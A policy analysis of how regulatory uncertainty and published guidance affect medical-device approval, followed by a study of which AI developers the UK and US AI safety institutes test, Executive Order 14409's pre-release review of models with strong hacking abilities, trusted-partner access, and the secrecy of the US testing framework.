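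The pioneers waited 7.2 months longer for approval. Stern gives the difference as 34%, but that figure is the coefficient (0.3376) from a regression on the logarithm of approval time, which means the wait was about 40% longer (e^0.3376 − 1 ≈ 0.40). Devices that came second or later in a category showed no clear delay. For drugs, where companies follow a well-established sequence of trials, she found instead that approval took about 2% longer with each later place in the order of entry.

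Stern's estimate of the cost of the delay is rougher. A survey of about a fifth of device companies had put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million. At an interest rate of 11.5% a year, tying up that sum for 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million, or 7% of the total. This assumes that the company has spent all $94 million before the wait begins, which is too pessimistic. She also suggests that the delay could cost 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. For this figure, she treats delayed sales as lost and assumes that a device earns 38% of its lifetime revenue in its first three years, because Medtronic got 38% of one year's sales from recent products.

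Reviewers' unfamiliarity with a new technology does not seem to explain the delay. Stern tested this on eight kinds of heart device, each spread over several product codes. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, reached the market in the 1980s, but some later designs received new codes. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the first device in one of those later codes should have faced a shorter delay. But being first in a code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months, and being the first device of its kind added no further delay.

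Those estimates are less certain than Stern suggests. She calls the increases significant at the 1% level, but the smaller one is only twice its standard error, which puts it nearer the 5% level. With only eight kinds of device, the estimate for new technology has a margin of error of about eleven months either way, so technology could still matter a good deal.

Her preferred explanation is that companies and reviewers did not know what a good application should contain. Acorn Cardiovascular, for example, thought in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

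### What published guidance changes

Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA published guidance for four groups of heart devices, covering nine product codes. One group was drug-eluting stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug to stop it narrowing again. By the time that guidance appeared, companies had submitted five of these stents and the FDA had cleared four. The average approval time then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8 for drug-eluting stents, and by 2.8 to 5.5 months in the other three groups. When Stern matched the devices with similar ones that had no guidance, her most cautious estimate was a fall of 6.1 months, or 41%.

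Only 15 of the 64 devices in this comparison came after the guidance, and all 15 date from 2008 or later. The study's main sample stops at 2007 because slow applications from recent years would still be awaiting a decision and so missing from the data. These missing applications could make guidance look more effective than it was. The FDA may also have written guidance once it was familiar with a type of device, when approvals would have sped up anyway. Still, approval times fell a lot in all four groups, and it would be surprising if clear requirements had no effect on speed.

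The evidence on new firms is much thinner. Stern found that small private companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in heart devices and 14.3% to 23.0% of later entrants, depending on which of three definitions she used. Their share was higher among later entrants under every definition, but none of the differences is significant at the 5% level. Heart devices have 55 product codes, which implies only about four to ten small pioneers. Stern did not test whether more small companies applied once guidance was available.

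If the pattern is real, uncertainty favours companies that can afford to go first or to wait for someone else to. Stern recommends publishing guidance earlier and encouraging companies to work on test standards with the FDA before they apply. That would help a small pioneer, whereas guidance published after four approvals can only help later applicants. It would also give companies already talking to the FDA a chance to shape the standard.

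Another chapter of the thesis suggests that established companies may value a rival getting a new category of device approved. Stern examined votes at 110 meetings of the expert committees that advise the FDA on new drugs and devices. Advisers with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device, and the difference came from advisers with ties to the applicant's competitors. They may have been trying to make approval easier for those competitors' later products. But Stern's analysis is preliminary, and she acknowledges that people who take industry money may simply be more optimistic about technology.

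### How much testing is worth the wait?

A shared method makes each test cheaper, but a regulator still has to decide how much testing to require. More testing gives doctors better information but makes patients wait longer for new devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured that trade-off for coronary stents between 2004 and 2013.

At the time, the FDA required evidence that a high-risk device was safe and effective, which usually meant large randomised trials. In Europe, companies needed a certificate of safety and performance from a notified body, and could usually get one with smaller, cheaper trials. Grennan and Town compared the two markets using monthly purchases by 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK.

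| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before going on sale | 85.7% | 20.1% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total trial time (median) | 28 months | 19 months |
| Manufacturers in the market (average) | 4 | 21 |
| Stents on sale (average) | 11 | 39 |

Stents that reached the US had already been on sale in Europe for an average of ten months, and 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the US.

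The larger trials give more precise results. The margin of error on a rate p measured among n patients is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose every patient in a trial receives a new stent and 5% need a repeat procedure. The margin of error would put the rate between about 2.5% and 7.5% with 280 patients, and between 3.8% and 6.2% with 1,313. A doctor whose usual stent has a 7% rate could tell from the larger trial, but not the smaller one, that the new stent was better.

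To find out whether doctors valued this information, Grennan and Town studied stents sold in Europe while their makers ran trials for the American market. European doctors' use of these stents became steadier and rose over time, while their use of other stents did neither. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors seem to have been equally unsure about both groups. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from trials that the FDA required. They estimate that European welfare would have been 6.4% lower if the US had required as little testing as Europe did.

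This is unusually clear evidence of a spillover, which depended on publication and also rewarded companies that could afford an American trial. At an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month, the nine extra months of trials cost about $14 million, which helps to explain why the US had so few manufacturers. The gap in the number of manufacturers was smaller inside hospitals, where doctors used stents from an average of three in the US and five in Europe. Tested companies' advantage came from real information about their products, so it was not entrenchment in the sceptics' sense.

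Grennan and Town then built a model to estimate the best length of trial. Longer trials are more worthwhile when they cost less and when existing stents are good, because patients then lose less by waiting. Grennan and Town estimated that the best policy for stents would have required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's. They could not statistically distinguish American policy from this optimum, and estimated that Europe could gain 3% to 7% from more testing.

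Grennan and Town inferred these gains from which stents doctors chose and what hospitals paid, not from measurements of patients' health, though they checked their quality estimates against trial results. They left out any effect on inventions at an earlier stage. Coronary stents suit testing well because specialists follow the trial results closely. A large published trial might bring smaller gains for a device whose users rarely read journals.

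In 2017 the EU also increased the data that makers of high-risk devices must collect before and after approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of these rules, notes that until 2026 the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It also describes a newer economic model in which a long assessment uses up part of a device's patent. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for Europe by about 13%. That would compensate companies for the wait, but it would also keep competitors out for longer.

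### NEST and the data that come after approval

A regulator could avoid some of the delay by approving devices sooner and learning from their use. Grennan and Town found almost no such learning in Europe, where nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome. They estimate that welfare would rise by 15% to 18% in the extreme case where doctors learned as much from data on ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost.

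The United States set up the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST) to collect such data. The FDA gave the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership, $3 million in seed money for NEST's coordinating centre. Citeline's *Next Steps For NEST* reported that a draft agreement on the fees device makers pay the FDA also included funding for NEST. AI Analytics' *Establishment of the National Evaluation System for health Technology Coordinating Center (NESTcc)*, a copy of a federal grant record, lists a further $6 million in 2020 for a project due to end in August 2021.

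MDIC promised "responsible sharing" of evidence, a phrase that doesn't specify who gets to see it. The early plans focused on manufacturers. A year after the launch, according to Citeline's *NEST Coordinating Center At Year One*, the centre wanted a data network by the end of the year that manufacturers could use to support applications to the FDA. Used that way, data from one approved device help its maker get the next approval, and competitors and patients may never see them.

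The NESTcc website was still online in 2026, describing the centre as an MDIC initiative and acknowledging the FDA's grant, but that does not show whether the network was producing results in 2025 or 2026. NEST has yet to demonstrate a public record in which a hospital or a rival company could look up how a named device has performed since approval, which would matter most to outsiders.

### Are patients safer?

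Stern explicitly did not address the tradeoff between speed and safety. Grennan and Town could not settle the question either, because Europe and the US required similar evidence of safety and differed mainly on effectiveness. They mention that the Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between the two regions, and that the FDA replied with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved but it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients. The FDA chose those cases to support its argument, so they do not show how often Europe approved harmful devices.

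The most relevant evidence on harm is Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*, which combines FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study what happened when the US relaxed its rules for some devices. More firms entered, and innovation increased, especially among smaller and less experienced companies. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced greater legal liability. Rogers thinks standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before approval. If so, shared test methods may have helped keep patients safe, but Rogers studied the removal of requirements, so the effect of the methods alone is unknown.

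The missing study would compare harm to patients before and after the FDA qualifies a tool, using similar devices with no such tool as a control. The FDA already has some of the data, because a company that relies on a qualified tool can give the tool's number on the cover sheet of its application. The agency could link those applications to later injuries, recalls and insurance claims, and count how many of the applicants were new to the market.

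Twenty-one tools, eight of them questionnaires, may be too few to show reliably whether shared test methods make devices safer. Guidance documents would give researchers a larger sample. Stern counted 162 on medical devices, most of them for moderate-risk products, and researchers could compare devices from before and after each document's publication.

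## Which AI developers do government institutes test, and who decides?

The British and American AI safety institutes mainly test unreleased models from a handful of large American companies. No law requires those companies to take part, so this pre-deployment testing at first depended on what each developer agreed to. In 2026 the White House began making some of the decisions too, including which companies could use a new model first and when Britain could test it.

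### Unequal budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power and can put over £15 million into grants for outside researchers.

CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget, ABC News reported, even though the leading developers are American. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held the job for four days in spring 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI now reports informally to a White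 House office. Some critics expect this arrangement to politicise its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money. In June a House committee had approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI's budget limits how many developers it can test. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, or about two a month since its first agreements in 2024. If it spent its entire budget on evaluations at that rate, each would cost around $400,000. The true figure is lower, because the centre also does research and develops best practice with industry. But it can't test everything that every developer makes, so somebody has to choose which systems it evaluates.

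### What an access agreement provides

CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, so its test results depend on both what it can do and how reliably it refuses. Testing a version that does not refuse shows what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

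The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret material to check, for instance, whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

In return, the developer gets tests that its own staff lack the security clearance to run. It also gets a regular contact in government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI.

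The arrangement carries some risk for the developer. Theft is most damaging when the stolen model has no safeguards, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models on federal systems could attract attackers. Officials may also ask awkward questions about how the developer designed and trained its model.

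OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, and both continue under updated memoranda. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had not signed in late June, but the White House was pressing it to submit its models (Hale, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, 2026), so the government was not trying to exclude it.

In Britain, UK AISI writes of working with "top AI companies" and gives no criteria for choosing them.

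### Developers without an agreement

An institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, because the model's parameters are public and anyone can run it. CAISI, for example, has published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore get a government test without asking, but it learns the results at the same time as its rivals.

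This puts developers that publish their models' parameters at a disadvantage, because they gain the most from a warning before release. If UK AISI finds a fault in an OpenAI model the week after launch, OpenAI can change the model on its own servers, but a company that has published its parameters cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

The American scheme for reviewing models before release, which the White House completed in August 2026, covers only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies submit these models voluntarily, and the scheme does not restrict open models that have already been released. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts Meta and Nvidia, which are developing open models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.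 So Meta and Nvidia, both very large American firms, may escape a review that their closest rivals face, as may Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

Foreign developers of closed models have a different problem, because the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, leads the technical side of the American review. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign company giving the agency its unreleased model could raise security concerns in its own country. Such a company might prefer testing by UK AISI, or by a similar body at home if there is one. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes like Britain's (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

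Academics and small companies can at least use some of the institutes' tools. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Academics can also apply for UK AISI's safety research grants, but a grant doesn't by itself give them access to unreleased models.

A company can also work with an institute without submitting a model. Scale AI, a large data company, has published a test of chemical risks called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This may become a useful way for firms that build tests to work with institutes. It also means a private company is helping to decide what the government measures, much as carmakers did at Michigan's proving grounds.

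I would expect most small developers to lose little by staying outside for now.

A model a year behind the leaders is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the institutes haven't already seen in a stronger one, and its developer avoids the legal work, the risk of leaks and any delay if it isn't tested. A small company's specialised model, say for designing proteins, would be an exception if it were more dangerous in its own field than anything from OpenAI.

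AI developers that stay out of government testing could find it harder to compete if customers start to ask for it. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard everyone has to meet, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

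1. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model passes a threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

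A developer can also ask the government whether a model it is still building would pass the threshold. The text does not limit this to large companies.

The process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI has no named role, although the agencies must consult the commerce secretary through the head of NIST.

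Under the order, this section also does not authorize any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statutory basis, which the order does not invoke.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that other developers took this as a threat, which made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The centre, a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been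 legitimate. Even so, a developer that had just seen a competitor lose its main products would think hard before declining an invitation from the same government.

A developer can't look up the threshold because it is classified. De Mooy accepts that the tests should stay secret but thinks the threshold should be public. She points out that for decades, American export rules stated publicly which strengths of encryption needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

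This kind of secrecy is hardest on newcomers, much as unclear requirements seem to have delayed the first medical device of each type in Stern's study. OpenAI has been through several government evaluations and can guess what the testers will try, while a start-up whose model reaches the threshold for the first time has much less basis for guessing.

The delay could also be worse for a newcomer. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time, whatever the size of the company. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 during the review of GPT-5.6, while a start-up with only one serious model would have nothing else to sell. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on the time between then and public release.

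The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed its gaps, including uncertainty over which models it covers.

### GPT-5.6 and the first trusted partners

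The first big test of the idea was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model only to a small group at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

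On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI informed the government as a courtesy. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Neither OpenAI nor the government published criteria for choosing the companies, and OpenAI's announcement did not name them. The administration cleared a general release by 8 July.

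A twelve-day head start could matter a good deal for security, though it is short for most purposes. A software company with early access can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own code before attackers have the model. A competitor without early access has to start searching on the same day as the attackers. If the competitor is smaller, customers may conclude that it is also less safe, which could be true for those few weeks.

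There is a good public reason to give some firms that advantage, since a flaw in a widely used operating system or a power company's control software can harm millions of people who have no say in the matter. The order also directs CISA, in another section, to help smaller organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the clause on trusted partners doesn't require anyone to include them.

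Without criteria, outsiders can't check whether the 20 companies were the ones whose security mattered most or the ones that OpenAI and the White House knew best. De Mooy calls the list of approved organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process. She writes that about 100 organisations had access by August, and she expects that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president withholding approval from one developer while clearing a rival in which his family has invested, but it gives no example of this happening.

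Before the government became involved, Anthropic and OpenAI limited early use of their strongest models to partners they chose themselves, through programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. The government now has to approve both lists, according to a CNBC report summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. A company choosing alone can favour its best customers or refuse a competitor, so officials might be fairer. They could also publish a rule and apply it to everyone more easily than a company could, which makes the lack of one harder to excuse.

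OpenAI accepted the limited release as a short-term step but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. A company seeking government protection from competition would have no obvious reason to complain, but the restriction also reduced OpenAI's sales, giving it a commercial motive to object.

### Britain loses access for 17 days

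In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them, as Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day. An unnamed senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

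Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI had usually tested such models before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had again allowed American developers to give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. UK AISI probably went without some models for longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

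UK AISI could presumably have tested the publicly released models like any other customer, but only with their safeguards on and only after release, too late for its findings to change the release.

UK AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's budget, but it still could not get these models when the White House objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model, and only legislation could give it that power. Even a British law might not help much if a company's own government had told it to wait. The institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because they can stop cooperating at any time. That doesn't mean it goes easy on them, but a crash-test laboratory doesn't have this problem because it can buy any car from a dealer.

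UK AISI didn't need anyone's permission during those 17 days to download and test an open model from Alibaba.

### Large firms or large risks?

The simplest defence of the institutes is that they test the biggest companies because those companies build the most dangerous models, and it has considerable merit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, and the order selects models by what they can do, not by who made them. CAISI carries out only about two evaluations a month, and it would learn far more from testing the next model in the Mythos class than from testing the tenth-best chatbot.

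The list of partners fits this explanation fairly well, although Microsoft and Meta are behind the leaders, and CAISI signed one and the White House pursued the other. Officials may have expected them to catch up, or may simply notice very large companies more easily. Some smaller developers have also had contact with the government. The start-up Reflection AI attended a White House briefing on the planned order alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. None of the published accounts describes either institute refusing a developer's request for a test, but small developers have little reason to ask, and a refusal would probably stay private.

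The burden in 2026 also fell mostly on the leading developers. Anthropic lost its best models for nineteen days and OpenAI had to delay a launch, while developers of open models faced no review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about an oligopoly of closed developers than about Chinese competition. These effects make it seem unlikely that the government intended to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

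The leading companies did gain familiarity with the people in charge. OpenAI spent a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch. A start-up with a similar model would have had to find out which officials to contact. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company would do this if it wanted better testing or if it expected to be good at passing the tests, so we can infer little about its motives from the lobbying.

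Risk explains whose models the government tests, and a model's hacking ability is a reason to keep it from most people for a while, but neither determines which 20 companies should have it in the meantime. A fair comparison for that choice is France's health data call, where applicants could read the thirteen criteria and the weight of each before they applied. Companies hoping to become trusted partners had no such list, so one that missed out on GPT-5.6 in June could not have known what it lacked.

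## What do government AI institutes publish, and what stays secret?

Government AI institutes publish a lot about how to test models and how fast models are improving, but much less about how particular closed models performed in tests. In 2026 the US government also kept the rules of its new testing scheme secret. Small developers had the most reason to want those rules.

### From named results to private findings

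Government AI institutes disclose the most in reports on a single named model. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports compared each model with others on tests of hacking, biology and software development.

A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pooled its results instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and is not intended to compare specific models or developers. The trend lines follow the best score so far, so a model that never set a record does not affect them.

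Pooled results can still be useful. By the end of 2025, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A government could use that figure to plan its cyber defences, but it's little help to a company choosing a chatbot. UK AISI also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards. The executive summary names neither model, so a bank can't tell from it which has the stronger safeguards.

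The institute was fairly open about its methods. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, for chemistry and biology, and tested them on people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. It normally ran each task ten times per model. It withheld the details of high-risk tasks, so outsiders can judge the design of the tests but can't rerun them.

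Test software and written methods are useful to any developer, including one that no institute would invite. The best-known example is UK AISI's free Inspect software. CAISI's equivalents are mostly documents, which NIST says include guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models, on monitoring systems after release, and on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In November 2026 CAISI asked for comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability people gain from a system's help. These documents are infratechnologies in Tassey's sense, and a start-up can use them without permission.

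Other findings go only to developers and officials. UK AISI uses its findings in daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

In the United States, most of CAISI's evaluations of AI models evidently stayed private. CAISI had completed more than 40 when NIST announced new access agreements in May 2026, including some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's list of the centre's updates has about twenty entries of all kinds, and only about five announce tests of a named developer's models. One report can cover several models, so the difference between the two counts is not the exact number of unpublished evaluations.

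### Why are the detailed American reports about Chinese models?

Since mid-2025 CAISI's detailed public reports have mostly concerned Chinese open-weight models. The first covered DeepSeek's models, which NIST said lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed this up as "American AI dominates".

CAISI (2025) released a further evaluation in December that included a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model went along with when answering questions from a prepared set. Censorship matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers, but a score based on one government's talking points can only detect that government's influence.

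CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, shows how such reports can give buyers information missing from a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's technical report presented the model as competitive with the best American ones. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that DeepSeek had not reported, such as an unpublished programming test and hacking challenges. The model did worse on several of these. Overall, it trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

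CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is a 21-page report on a model from another Chinese company. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed.

One innocent explanation for the imbalance is that CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement, so it owes the developer no confidentiality. Its American partners, by contrast, expect discretion in return for access. Public warnings are also more necessary when the developer can't recall the model.

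But that doesn't explain everything, because all the open-weight models named in NIST's list of updates are Chinese, although some American companies also publish their models' parameters. The reports evidently serve American industrial policy as well as safety. A sceptic could fairly say that a public institute publicises the faults of its partners' foreign competitors while keeping its partners' faults private.

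Slanted findings would be a worse problem than secrecy, but the evidence on this is reassuring. In 2026, UK AISI published a study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. On narrow tasks, it found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 too. In December 2025, UK AISI had cited outside data that put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 fall within that range. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar capability, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's summary from the year before.

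The British study also named the closed American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. CAISI's reports include American models, but as a baseline for evaluating Chinese ones.

The commercial effect is less one-sided than the choice of subjects. Warnings about DeepSeek probably help OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products, but the US government's opinion that Z.ai's model was probably the best of its kind is excellent publicity for Z.ai.

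### The reported halt in June 2026

A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

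Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise CAISI lacked and wanted the two to work together. But he thought published findings helped later researchers and made the American market for models and benchmarks more competitive. He singled out CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws as something businesses could use to avoid unsafe products.

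CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, eight days after Budd's office released the letter. An assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed its release in August. NIST's list also includes a joint exercise with UK AISI from that summer and the new documents on methods. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too broad in describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The pause either ended early or never covered Chinese models and test methods. It's hard to say what it did stop, because CAISI had published little about its American partners' models even before June.

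The same story reported critics' fears that CAISI, now that it answers informally to a White House office, might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, and the agreement between the British and American results on GLM-5.2 is slight evidence against this. But officials can bias what the public knows without changing any findings, by choosing which reports to publish.

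The AP also reported that in September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Published test results would be one of the few outside checks on whether the companies followed the pact.

### Seven unpublished pages

A White House official announced on 3 August that the voluntary testing framework was ready but gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The next day, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies.

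Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the rulebook. A covered model reportedly has to be closed, be state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the government would hold each model in a high-security environment and limit access even for the developer's employees.

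That last point could be expensive for a company that uses its newest model to write code or do research, and a small developer might want to know about it a year in advance. Companies working on open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them. Some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models, though they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. Gold (2026) first reported the letter for Semafor in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI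 framework*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the framework's preview.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to learn the framework's contents, the participating companies and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

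The reply did include an index of what the government was holding back, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out its contents:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
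| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved "trusted partners", June to September | 46 | National security, cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

The officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not usefully separate out any harmless parts. That may be true of the messages, but it's harder to believe of a seven-page set of rules that officials had already discussed with a room full of companies. Releasing the rules with the sensitive lines blacked out would have given the coalition part of what it asked for. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the documents in the material it reviewed.

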